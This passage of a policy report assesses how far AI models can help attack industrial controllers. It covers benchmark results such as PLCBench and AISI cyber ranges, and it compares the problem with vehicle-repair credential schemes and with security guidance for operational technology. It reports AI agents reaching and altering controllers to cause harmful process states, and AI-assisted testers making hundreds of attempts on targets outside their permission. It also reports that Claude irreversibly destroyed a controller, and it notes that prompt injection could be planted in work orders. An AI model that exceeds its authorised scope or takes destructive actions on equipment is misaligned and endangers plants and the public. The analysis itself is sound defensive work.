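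AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

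Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, not a power plant as its name might suggest. It is still relevant to plants because the intruders in the TRITON attack and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid entered through office networks, and Mythos Preview first got stuck on office computing. The GPT-6 models seem to have no public score on the industrial range.

### From access to physical effect

Earlier attackers often reached controllers without achieving much, so it matters more to test what a model does after reaching one. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four real commercial PLCs from four manufacturers. Each controller ran four simulated processes in turn: a single tank, a heated process, a vessel in which both level and temperature mattered, and a set of four connected tanks.

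The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal such as an overfull tank, and regular readings from the process. It did not receive the controller's program or an explanation of its stored values, and it had to work out how to communicate with the controller. It was limited to 100 actions and one hour. An attempt counted as a success only if records hidden from the agent showed that the harmful state lasted 30 seconds without a break. This standard is strict because it excludes instructions that the controller accepts but that have no effect on the process, and changes that the controller corrects a moment later.

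Five models each made 48 attempts, three for every combination of controller and process.

| Model | Successful attempts (of 48) | Combinations solved at least once (of 16) | Combinations solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 (79%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 3 | 0 |

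The overall rate of 31% therefore describes none of the models well except Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 accounts for half of all the successes.

The failures came mostly at two points. In 98 of the 240 attempts, the agent never managed to read any data from the controller. Of these, 96 involved two of the four controllers, which only GPT-5.5 and Gemini ever got through to. Unfamiliar equipment held back most of the models, but Zhou and colleagues consider this a shrinking obstacle rather than a lasting one. Their view fits Wieczorek's argument that obscurity protects rare equipment less than it used to.

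In another 62 attempts, the agent changed a value that the process depended on but did not achieve the goal. After making such a change, agents succeeded in 25 of 34 attempts on the single tank but only 11 of 33 on the four connected tanks, where changing one level disturbs the others. Similarly, in past real attacks, gaining access was often easy but controlling the physical outcome was hard.

In 141 of the 142 laboratory attempts in which an agent read data, it also changed data. This shows that an agent that can read a controller can usually change it too, unless someone has set the controller up to prevent that. The researchers had deliberately left these controllers writable, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents could do both in real plants.

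In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents more detailed readings from the process. The share of attempts that went from a relevant change to a sustained harmful state rose from 44% to 64%, while the agents' ability to reach the controllers stayed the same. A technician would want this kind of information for a diagnosis and would be tempted to paste it into a chat. The agents in the experiment could also write to the controllers. Without that access, the readings would have had no direct effect on the process.

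PLCBench tested models with no operator watching, and it did not examine damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant, or how well defences would work. The researchers included a combination only after their own script had achieved the harmful goal on it, so every task had a solution, which may not be true in a real plant. However, the researchers work at universities and don't appear to have anything to sell, which is unusual in this field.

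### The destroyed controller

The security company Forescout gave Claude a harder job in an experiment published in September 2026. It asked Claude to adapt a working attack on one model of PLC to a similar model. The aim was to run Forescout's own code on the controller, which gives deeper control than changing a few stored values. Claude had the earlier attack, the controller's built-in software and the physical device to work with.

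Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of help. A researcher steered it away from dead ends, corrected its false leads and supplied technical context. Partway through, the team had to switch to a stronger Claude model. The last stage cost $535.74 in computing and took 8 hours 32 minutes, spread over several days. Claude spent most of that time on a single obstacle. Once it had overcome that obstacle, two harmless demonstrations were running within 12 minutes.

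Forescout then asked Claude to extend the attack, and one of Claude's attempts permanently destroyed the controller. The company acknowledges that the same researcher could have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and would still have had a working device. The uplift for that expert on this task was therefore probably negative. A beginner would also have gained little, because they could not have given Claude the help it needed.

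Forescout thinks that, for now, the difficulty and cost of attacking industrial controllers make such attacks less attractive than easier ones. The company sells security products for this kind of equipment, so it has no obvious reason to play down the threat. It worries that AI could eventually make each additional model of controller cheaper to attack, although human researchers can already work on several in parallel.

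The destroyed controller also matters for ordinary maintenance, because Claude was doing what the researcher had asked when it made an irreversible mistake. Forescout sees a more immediate risk in an authorised agent taking a wrong action on physical equipment than in an agent deciding to attack. A technician who lets an agent write to a live controller takes a similar risk, although most repairs are less delicate than this experiment. Kersting and Benndorf's rule that the engineer must confirm each deployment would help only if the engineer could recognise the dangerous step.

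### A model waterworks

To improve defences, PNNL used Claude to attack its model of a water treatment works. This exercise, called adversary emulation, reproduces an attack so that defenders can see what they miss, make changes and run it again. PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours with Claude instead of several weeks (Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*).

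That is the most impressive time saving in any of these tests, but also one of the least certain, because it rests on PNNL's estimate rather than a timed comparison with people doing the same job. PNNL's specialists had also built tools beforehand that helped Claude act on the network, and Anthropic does not say whether the three hours include that work. Anthropic makes Claude and benefits from reports that Claude helps protect waterworks. However, when a supplied tool failed, Claude recognised the failure and found another known way to reach the same result, which suggests some independence.

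The model was Claude Sonnet 4, in the summer of 2025. A more recent laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen had stronger results. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They moved physical equipment within minutes, and in one case got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, even though the industrial systems were unfamiliar to them. But Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, and a perfect score may mean that the scenarios were too easy to show the models' limits.

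### How much does AI help a person?

The closest evidence for what a trial on OT might find comes from penetration testing, in which people break into a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people, paired those with similar experience, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to work with an AI coding agent and the other to work without AI. Each person had eight hours to attack a copy of the same test network. The researchers also ran the AI agent alone.

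| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the uplift was large. But the best individual score came from someone without AI, which suggests that the most skilled people gain less.

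The middle row of the table shows why capability evaluations can mislead. People who used the agent got inside the network more than four times as often as people who did not. The agent alone found plenty of weaknesses on the outside of the network but never got inside. A test that measured only whether the model could reach the internal network would have given it zero, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that it was no help with that task. The agent was run alone only once, so luck may have affected that result.

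Yu and colleagues also found that people with AI made 505 attempts on targets outside their permission, compared with 8 by people without it, although four participants were responsible for most of them. Such an attempt may only break the rules on an office network, but it would be worse on a plant network, where an unexpected message can disrupt an old controller.

Studies in biology suggest that uplift on computer-based tasks may not carry over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks and were randomly assigned access to AI models or only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies and reports that this trial, with 153 participants, found no significant difference on the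 main measure and a modest benefit on intermediate steps. It also lists a study of computer-based biology tasks, apparently *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which AI made novices about four times as accurate.

An attack on a controller falls somewhere between the two kinds of task. The attacker works at a keyboard, as in the computer-based study, but success depends on how a physical process responds. Both biology studies used models from 2025, so they are better evidence of the gap between the two kinds of task than of how much AI helps today.

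A trial on OT could follow the design that Yu and colleagues used, with a test bench like PLCBench's in place of the office network. The most informative participants would be people who know office networks but not industrial equipment, since Dragos says far more attackers fit that description. The group without AI would need manuals and a search engine, or the trial would measure the value of having any information at all. Keeping AI away from that group would be hard, because search engines now include AI answers and participants can use a chatbot at home in the evening, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns about similar trials in chemistry and biology. Both would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

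### From a test score to actual harm

None of the tests covers everything an attacker would have to do. The table lists what the testers supplied and what they left out.

| Test | What the testers supplied | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Information about the targets | Carrying out the plan |
| AISI's Cooling Tower | Access to the network | Defenders, and any penalty for setting off an alarm |
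| PLCBench | A connection to the controller, a description of the process, live readings | Operators, and equipment that could break |
| Forescout | A working attack on a similar controller, the device itself, an expert | A process for the controller to run |
| PNNL | Purpose-built tools | A timed comparison with people |

Tests like PLCBench give the model access to the controller. For a well-run plant, this is the largest simplification, and the Monterrey intruder failed at the stage it skips. For the utilities attacked in July 2026, it is hardly a simplification, because their controllers were reachable from the internet. Such tests are therefore fairly realistic for the worst-protected sites but provide little evidence about the others.

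The effect of supplied tools is easier to measure. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, the computerised switching stations of a power grid. The models were good at reading configuration files and worse at acting on simulated live equipment. In a comparison on the live tasks, specialised tools raised GPT-5.1's score from 60% to 98% and raised the score of Qwen3.5, a model with downloadable weights, from 26% to 82%. Much of a model's apparent skill may therefore come from the people who built its tools. This is reassuring only while such tools are hard to get, and once someone has built one, others could reuse it.

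Defences are harder to assess because the tests mostly leave them out. In PLCBench, a tank could stay too full for 30 seconds without anyone noticing. At the pumping station, the high-high float would have set off an alarm, and a technician could have taken manual control, as staff at several American utilities did in July. A separate safety instrumented system might have acted even sooner. But a small station at night may have nobody within an hour's drive, and some of the attackers in July reportedly disabled alarms.

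Testers in the AISI and CAISI evaluations also switched off the commercial models' safeguards, so the scores measure what those models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

### Why the scores may be too low

Several features of these tests instead make the scores understate what AI models can do, and the age of the models tested is probably the most important. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.5, the best performer in PLCBench. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models it tested were well ahead of that trend.

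Limits on time and computing also lower scores. AISI allowed each attempt on its ranges up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and found that performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 28 attempts within 50 actions and in 38 within 100, so a longer limit might have turned some of its ten failures into successes. On the four connected tanks, every agent that made a relevant change but missed the goal ran out of actions or time. A patient attacker would not face these limits unless someone noticed the attempts.

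The setups were often basic. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that a more capable setup could have given the models more of an advantage. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which is reasonable for measuring what an agent will do but can understate what it is able to do. In most of these tests, the model worked without a person, although the trial by Yu and colleagues suggests that a person and a model can get further together than either can alone.

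The lack of defences in the tests hardly matters for an exposed controller that nobody is watching, and the newest models would probably do better against one than the published scores. No public test reliably shows what models could do to a staffed plant with a separate safety system. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would be a better guide if they included industrial equipment.

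## How does the vehicle trade separate repair from theft and tampering?

A car thief and a driver who has lost every key both need a new key that the car will accept. Locksmiths and garages have had to tell them apart for decades, and they rely on identity checks, registers of approved technicians and laws about tools. Some of these measures could also work for industrial equipment.

Theft is easier to screen for than tampering. A thief wants access to somebody else's car, so a locksmith who checks ownership has a good chance of catching him. But the person who wants a truck's emissions controls removed is usually its owner, and ownership papers don't show what the owner plans to do. The trade has separate rules for tampering.

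### Repairs that touch security or safety

An immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless the car recognises the key, so someone with the right access must register a replacement key before it can start the car. Zealander's *SERMI Explained* lists key programming, immobiliser repairs, the re-initialisation of control units and some software updates as work that needs security-related information.

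Manufacturers also use software to tie some replacement parts to a single car. This makes a stolen part harder to resell, but it can also make a sound part from a scrapped car unusable. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) complain about the second effect in *Closing Shop*, a report published in November by repair campaigners. They add that even releasing an electronic parking brake now takes a laptop or tablet.

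With brakes and airbags, the main danger is a bad repair. A workshop may switch off an airbag system so that it can't go off while a mechanic is working, and then has to make sure it works again before the car leaves. Replacement parts can also be dangerous. In July 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, warned that faulty replacement airbag inflators had killed three people, and knowing who owned the cars would not have prevented those deaths.

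Emissions controls are the closest vehicle equivalent to the stuck float at the pumping station. Many diesel engines clean their exhaust with a fluid, and if that system fails, the software cuts the engine's power or speed to make the operator get it repaired. A driver who loses power on the road, or a farmer who loses it at harvest, has a strong reason to want the restriction removed.

### What harm has there been?

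In the best-known vehicle hack, in July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its cellular connection while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a highway. Nobody was hurt. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The research showed that an attacker could interfere with a moving car from far away, but the work took two specialists a long time, and criminals seem to have had little use for the ability.

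Theft is far more common. Autobody News' *Bridge OEM Collision Repair Info Gap, Prevent High-Tech Car Theft with NASTF* reports that US vehicle thefts exceeded one million a year in 2022 and 2023, and calls the tools for making new key fobs the leading way to steal a car. The article covers an organisation that restricts such tools, and its description is probably incomplete, since many of the cars stolen in those years were Hyundai and Kia models sold without immobilisers, which thieves could take without any electronics. US thefts fell to about 850,000 in 2024. The British government has said that electronic devices are involved in about 40% of vehicle thefts in Britain.

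Emissions tampering has probably done the most damage to people other than the owner. EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about ten years. The owners wanted the work done and businesses sold them the means to do it, so nobody had to break into the trucks.

### The American registry

The National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a non-profit set up by carmakers, repairers and toolmakers, keeps a registry of "vehicle security professionals". Members can buy key and immobiliser codes from the manufacturers' websites. According to NASTF's *VSP Registry (SDRM)*, many manufacturers also use the registry to control immobiliser resets, some programming, and access to the secure gateway, which blocks certain commands from the diagnostic port.

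Applicants for a NASTF credential must work for a genuine business that serves vehicle owners and must pass a criminal background check. NASTF's *What documentation do I need to provide?* also requires liability insurance of at least $500,000 per event and $1 million in total, and a locksmith licence where local law requires one. Each credential belongs to one person, so a garage owner may not share it with the rest of the shop, and a subcontractor must obtain information under a separate registration.

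NASTF's *VSP Registry & Secure Data Release Model Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025) requires new checks for each job. The technician must be with the customer and the vehicle, see the customer's driving licence and proof of ownership, and compare the papers with the vehicle identification number. The technician may use the code once and may not store it or send it electronically. If a theft report leads back to a member, NASTF suspends the account at once. Members must report any misuse they know of and answer an audit within seven days. Anyone NASTF rejects or suspends can appeal to a committee of seven that includes repairers, locksmiths, toolmakers and carmakers.

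Technicians must see the documents before they do the work, but they have five days to file the authorisation form before the system locks their account (NASTF, *Choosing a D1 Form*). This helps a locksmith called to a stranded driver at midnight, but it also means that a dishonest member could obtain codes for several days before the registry noticed a missing form. The registry therefore relies heavily on vetting people beforehand and being able to trace them afterwards.

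### The European scheme

SERMI, the European Union's scheme for security-related repair and maintenance information, serves a similar purpose. It is based on a 2021 EU regulation and covers workshops, makers of diagnostic tools and their employees, according to *The SERMI scheme for accessing vehicle security against theft information* from ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. Before SERMI, an independent garage needed a separate certificate from each manufacturer. Now each approved employee gets one digital certificate that covers keys, ignition, door locks and the control unit, according to Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Independent Operators (IOs)*.

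Independent assessment bodies, not carmakers, decide who gets access. According to Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Conformity Assessment Bodies*, these bodies approve businesses and use Digidentity's tools to invite employees and manage their authorisation status. A garage that competes with a carmaker's dealers has good reason to prefer this arrangement.

| | NASTF registry | SERMI |
|---|---|---|
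| Area | United States and Canada | European Union; voluntary in Britain |
| Who is vetted | The business and each user | The business and each employee |
| Who decides | NASTF | Independent assessment bodies |
| Check for each job | Identity, ownership papers, VIN | Customer and VIN |
| Record | Authorisation form within five days | Repair order |

DEKRA's *Security Related Vehicle Repair and Maintenance Information (SERMI)* describes the European job checks. According to *Access all areas*, from the British Institute of the Motor Industry, these checks create a record of who did what to which vehicle.

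According to the Independent Garage Association (2026), SERMI was due to start in Britain on 1 April 2026, and garages that already had a manufacturer's approval could keep using it. Carmakers there don't have to join. Garage Talk's *Voluntary SERMI UK scheme offers minimal business case for garages* reports the trade federation IAAF's argument that this gives garages less reason to pay for accreditation, since they can't be sure which brands it will give them access to. IAAF wants the scheme to be compulsory.

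### Do the schemes work?

Neither scheme seems to publish how many members it has suspended or how many thefts it has traced to members, so it is hard to say how much crime they prevent. The American registry charges $425 every two years, according to Autobody News. That is a small fee for a busy locksmith, although insurance adds to the expense and the forms take time.

The biggest known gap is outside the registry. Independent companies also make key-programming tools, and a tool that doesn't require a credential will work for anyone who has it. Thieves have broken into repair shops and locksmiths' vans, and ambushed locksmiths, to steal such tools. According to Autobody News, NASTF's next step is to require a member's credential before an independent company's tool will add a key. If toolmakers cooperate, a stolen tool would be worth much less, though older tools would presumably keep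 working.

### Emissions: what matters is how the vehicle ends up

US law treats emissions controls differently. The Clean Air Act prohibits anyone, including the owner, from tampering with them, but it allows a mechanic to disable a control for a repair if it works properly afterwards. In a letter to manufacturers dated 1 July 2026, EPA (2026) restated this rule and said that owners may also modify an engine in a temporary emergency if they restore it as soon as possible.

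According to CCJ's *EPA mandate*, manufacturers had cited the same law as a reason to withhold tools and software, arguing that sharing them could help people bypass emission controls illegally. EPA mostly favored repair. It had already applied the rule to farm machinery in February 2026, and said that many farmers were choosing older equipment without modern emission controls because they could fix it themselves. If that is right, withholding repair tools to protect emission controls led some farmers to use machines that lack modern ones.

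The July letter followed a presidential memorandum, the White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, which told EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against owners who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the memorandum and letter changed little. Since 1974 EPA has accepted repairs when the person making them has a "reasonable basis" for thinking emissions won't get worse, such as test results for the replacement part.

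That tolerance does not extend to the onboard diagnostic system, which reports whether the emissions controls are working. Under EPA's 2020 policy, interfering with this system may bring enforcement even if emissions stay the same, and Arnold & Porter see no sign that EPA has dropped this exception. The exception makes sense because accurate diagnostics let an owner or inspector find out that someone has disabled a control. If the diagnostics have been altered too, the vehicle may look fine.

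A rule like this needs enforcement, which has weakened. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop criminal tampering charges under the Clean Air Act. President Trump has also pardoned some people convicted of tampering with diagnostic systems. Civil penalties remain, and several states have their own laws.

In a July 2026 fact sheet, EPA (2026) describes a plan to remove the automatic power and speed restrictions from newly made engines, and asks for comments on doing the same for engines already in use. The change would remove one motive for illegal bypasses, but also the pressure to repair a system that really has failed, so pollution could rise or fall.

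### The dispute over the right to repair

Independent shops say that manufacturers use security as a pretext for sending customers to dealers. About one repair in five at independent shops needs the manufacturer's software, and 88% of the mechanics Wiens and colleagues surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked it. The mechanics estimated that buying the software, logging in and waiting took 1.25 hours each time. Wiens and colleagues estimate that this adds up to 83 million hours a year, worth $12 billion.

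The total is probably too high as a measure of waste. It values each hour at about $145, the rate a shop charges customers, which is much more than a mechanic earns. It also relies on mechanics' own estimates, from a survey run by campaigners whose cause appeals most to shops with a grievance. One of the organisations behind the survey, iFixit, sells repair parts and tools. The finding that shops turn work away is harder to dismiss. Being turned away is a bigger problem for owners who live far from a dealer, and more than a million Americans live over 100 miles from the nearest Nissan dealer.

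Carmakers reply that the restrictions protect safety, cybersecurity and compliance with emissions law, according to Reuters' *Trump signs memo making it easier for Americans to fix own vehicles* (2026). The Jeep research gave them a real example. Fiat Chrysler began fitting secure gateways a few years later, and so have other manufacturers. Wiens and colleagues want lawmakers to stop manufacturers from requiring gateway access for regular repairs, and to cap software prices at $100 a month or $1,000 a year per car.

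These demands are not equally risky. A price cap would have little effect on security, because a thief who can sell a stolen car won't be put off by a subscription fee. Opening the gateway carries more risk, and how much depends largely on what counts as a regular repair. Reading a fault code should be safe to allow for almost everyone, while a command that moves the brakes deserves more care.

#### Massachusetts and the federal regulator

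Massachusetts has gone furthest in opening up vehicle data. It passed repair laws in 2012 and 2020, as Techdirt's *Companies Are Simply Ignoring Many New State ‘Right To Repair’ Laws* (2024) notes. The 2020 law, which voters approved in a referendum, requires an open platform that gives owners of cars that transmit data wirelessly, and the repairers they choose, direct access to the cars' mechanical data. Manufacturers sued to stop it.

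In June 2023 NHTSA told 22 manufacturers that federal safety law overrode the state's requirement. It feared that an attacker could use open remote access to send dangerous commands to many vehicles at once. Repair groups were furious. In August the agency wrote to Massachusetts that manufacturers could comply by offering access over a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth, so that a repairer would have to be near the car.

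The second letter shows better than the first how such conflicts can end. The regulator worried mostly about scale and distance, and an independent mechanic seldom needs to command a car from another state. Requiring the mechanic to stand nearby leaves most repairs possible and makes an attack on thousands of cars much harder. It is less convenient, since a shop can't check a customer's car before it arrives. A federal judge rejected the manufacturers' lawsuit in February 2025, and they appealed.

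Other states have passed various repair laws, but Bode (2026) found in August that almost nobody was enforcing them. The federal REPAIR Act was still pending. Carmakers and dealers still disagreed with independent parts makers over who should get repair data, according to CBT News' *Trump signs memo backing Americans’ right to repair their own cars*.

#### Copyright law

US copyright law adds another barrier by prohibiting people from breaking the digital locks on software, including software in cars. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions, which come up for review every three years. Since 2015, one exemption has allowed owners to break these locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle. The Library extended it in 2018 to people who do the work for owners, and in 2024 added an exemption for accessing a vehicle's operational data.

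EPA opposed the original exemption because it expected people to use the exemption for tampering. The Library granted it anyway but did not excuse anyone from environmental or safety law. That division seems sensible, since copyright law is poorly suited to protecting air quality. However, the exemptions only allow people to get past a lock, and a separate ban on selling tools to do so remains. An owner with the legal right to repair a car may therefore have no lawful way to buy the necessary tools.

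### Britain's law on theft devices

Britain bans some tools directly. The Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to possess, make, import, adapt or supply an electronic device for use in stealing a vehicle or something inside it, with a maximum sentence of five years. Until now, police generally had to connect a device to a theft or attempted theft.

The law lets a court assume that the defendant intended the device for theft. During the committee debate, a supporter of the bill justified this by saying that the devices have few legitimate uses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025). Defendants can answer with facts only they are likely to know, such as that they run a company supplying legitimate devices. Under section 150 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and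 the prosecution must then disprove their claim beyond reasonable doubt.

The offence was probably not yet in force in late July 2026, though ministers may have brought it into force since. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, but parts of a British act often take effect later than the act itself. In late July the official text still marked section 150 as not in force, and the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the vehicle-theft measures among those awaiting a start date. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* and *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, from the vehicle-crime partnership NVCRP, both said that possession was already illegal, which was probably premature.

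A ban like this works best for devices that honest people rarely need. NVCRP gives police work, approved security testing and vehicle development as typical lawful reasons for having such a device. A diagnostic tablet would be a poor candidate for a ban because every garage has one, and an AI model that explains controllers is more like the tablet.

Britain also has an older offence of tampering with a vehicle. Since 1 January 2026, the offence has covered self-driving equipment and its software, according to Digital Policy Alert.

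### What would carry over to a factory or a waterworks?

NASTF already handles company-owned vehicles by having the technician check the requester's driving licence and proof of employment, such as a staff card. A supplier of controller passwords or engineering software could ask a waterworks employee for much the same, but it would still have to find out whether the employer wanted this particular change. A car owner can agree to a repair directly, while at a plant the permission may be in a work order that the supplier never sees.

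The rule that contractors use their own credentials would work well in industrial plants. Operators, maintenance staff, an outside firm and the vendor may all work on the same controller, and a shared login hides which of them changed a setting. Vitek Boden had left the contractor before he attacked Maroochy's pumping stations, so a personal credential that expired when he left might have removed some of his access, though he would still have had his radio equipment and his knowledge of the system.

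Most industrial equipment has no equivalent of the VIN and title. States register cars and record who owns them, but a used controller can change hands with no public record. A plant's own equipment list could take the place of the title, though small utilities may not keep one. The manufacturer could also compare serial numbers with its sales records.

NHTSA's compromise over distance closely resembles the physical key that controls write access on many controllers. The key protects against a campaign like that of July 2026 better than any check on documents, but it means a technician has to drive a long way when a remote pumping station fails at night.

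Plants could borrow the stricter treatment of diagnostics from emissions law. If a technician bypasses a pump's low-level stop for an hour, the operator can still see that the well is nearly empty, but altering the level reading or silencing the alarm removes the operator's means of noticing any other mistake. Few repairs require this except work on the sensors and alarms themselves, so a supplier should worry more about a request to hide a change from the operators than a request to make one.

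The credential schemes transfer less well to an assistant that only explains things. A key code opens one car, and NASTF can insist that the technician use it once and then discard it. An explanation of how a type of controller handles alarms applies to every controller of that type, and the reader still knows it after the repair. NASTF and SERMI also leave most repair knowledge open and check people who want the codes and functions that unlock a particular vehicle. For industrial equipment, that would mean checking people most carefully before giving them write access to a particular plant, and much less carefully when they ask what a fault code means.

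## What does security guidance ask of AI used near industrial equipment?

Security agencies tell industrial plants to limit what an AI system can reach and change, and to keep a person in charge of anything that affects safety. The vehicle trade similarly checks people most carefully when they want access to a particular car. Nearly all of the agencies' guidance is voluntary. The main binding rules on AI come from the European Union, and those for AI safety components in critical infrastructure won't apply until December 2027.

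### The joint principles on AI in operational technology

The most relevant document is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the joint guidance that singled out network and logic diagrams as valuable to attackers. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published it on 3 December 2025.

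CISA and its partners set out four principles for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Plants should understand the risks of AI and train their staff; decide whether a particular use justifies those risks; assign clear responsibilities and test the system; and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail. NSA (2025) says plants should add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. CISA and its partners also suggest first asking whether an established tool would do the job. At a pumping station, for example, a simple alarm for contradictory float signals might be enough.

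The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This advice, listed under reliability in a table of risks, is a strong recommendation rather than a ban. The word "make" leaves room for a model that only informs a decision, and elsewhere the agencies accept AI systems that recommend actions to operators.

Whether an assistant informs a decision or makes it depends on what the technician does with the answer. Suppose an assistant blames the low-low signal on a faulty float. If the technician overrides the stop without looking into the well, the model has in effect made the safety decision. The agencies want plants to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, including other sensors and their own senses.

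The agencies expect plants to use language models mostly on the business side, possibly with data exported from the OT network. They expect models used closer to the machinery to be narrower, predictive ones, such as those that learn from sensor data to flag a failing part. Both of their worked examples concern predictive maintenance. A plant that wants its technicians to ask a chatbot about a live fault therefore has to work out many of the details itself.

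An AI system that acts needs more oversight than one that only advises. Advice can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies are more wary of AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise plants to limit such control unless a person is in the loop. They also want logs to record the AI's actions under its own identity. Otherwise, an investigator might see only that a technician's account had changed a set point.

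The agencies prefer that the plant push selected readings out to a separate system, so that the AI has no standing connection into the OT network. They advise against sharing sensitive data with models hosted by outside parties. Even ordinary readings, such as pressure and flow, can reveal how a site operates, and a provider's model may retain them if it is trained on them.

If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. That requires staff who know how to run the equipment by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode this skill. Manual operation limited the harm at several American water utilities in July 2026, so losing the skill would make both attacks and breakdowns more damaging.

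### Older standards and newer guides

Much of the practical detail comes from general OT security guidance, which a plant can apply to an AI system as it would to other software or an outside contractor.

NIST's guide is the broadest. Its advice to test software changes before deploying them also applies to changes written by AI. Leaving a controller's key in the "Run" position stops both intruders and mistaken AI agents from reprogramming the controller. NIST is revising the guide, partly to align it with the current version of its general Cybersecurity Framework.

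IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, includes the concept of zones and conduits. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* explains that a plant groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and lets the zones communicate only along defined paths, called conduits. An assistant would normally belong in a different zone from the controllers, and someone would have to decide exactly which data may pass between them.

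Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its connectivity principles with partner agencies in January 2026. It recommends that the operational technology side start every connection, so that outsiders can't find an open entry point. Vendors who need access should connect through an intermediary system that controls and monitors the session. NCSC applies the principle of least privilege to machines as well as people, so each should have only the permissions its task requires. It also advises against giving monitoring and analytics systems direct control over equipment. Firewalls that inspect industrial messages can help enforce this by distinguishing read requests from write requests.

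NCSC also recognises that maintenance can hide an attack. Plants sometimes switch off monitoring rules during planned work to avoid false alarms, so NCSC advises them to check that the work is legitimate and to switch the rules back on afterwards.

The most detailed advice on making changes is in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which five US departments and agencies published in April 2026. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access just because it is inside the network. Under this guidance, specialists review a change's technical merits, its effect on safety and the disruption it may cause, and a manager formally authorises it before it is made. Staff back up the full system immediately before and after the change. Plants can set read and write permissions for individual values in a controller, grant powerful access only for a limited time, and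 record the session.

These controls could be dangerous if they kept a technician out during an overflow. CISA and its co-authors therefore call emergency access non-negotiable and ask for documented procedures and strict auditing. The NCSC wants any attempt to use an emergency account to trigger the highest-level alarm.

### Three assistants at the pumping station

Suppose the station's owner could have given the technician any of three assistants on the night the well was nearly full and neither pump was running.

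#### A chatbot with no connection

The technician types in the float signals and asks what is wrong. The chatbot can't start a pump or change the program, and an intruder who took over the chatbot account would have no direct route to the controller. But the technician has to supply all the information, so a mistyped alarm could produce a wrong answer. The technician might also paste in the whole program, including its passwords. The utility would probably have no record of the advice.

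The owner can reduce these risks only by setting rules for staff, such as limits on what they may share and checks they must make before overriding a protection. A tired technician can break these rules without anyone noticing.

#### An assistant that can read

In this setup, the station sends its levels, alarms and pump states to a separate server, and the assistant reads the copy. It can detect that the high-high and low-low signals contradict each other without relying on what the technician typed, but it can't observe the water directly.

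If data can flow only outwards, nobody can use this connection to send a command to the pumps. The network has to enforce that limit, because telling a model only to read is much weaker protection. In PLCBench, where nothing blocked writing, agents that read data almost always changed it too.

Collecting information about the station on one server creates a new risk. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use such collections to plan a more targeted attack. They also mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. An assistant that reads old work orders could give bad advice if an intruder had planted instructions in them.

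#### An assistant that can propose changes

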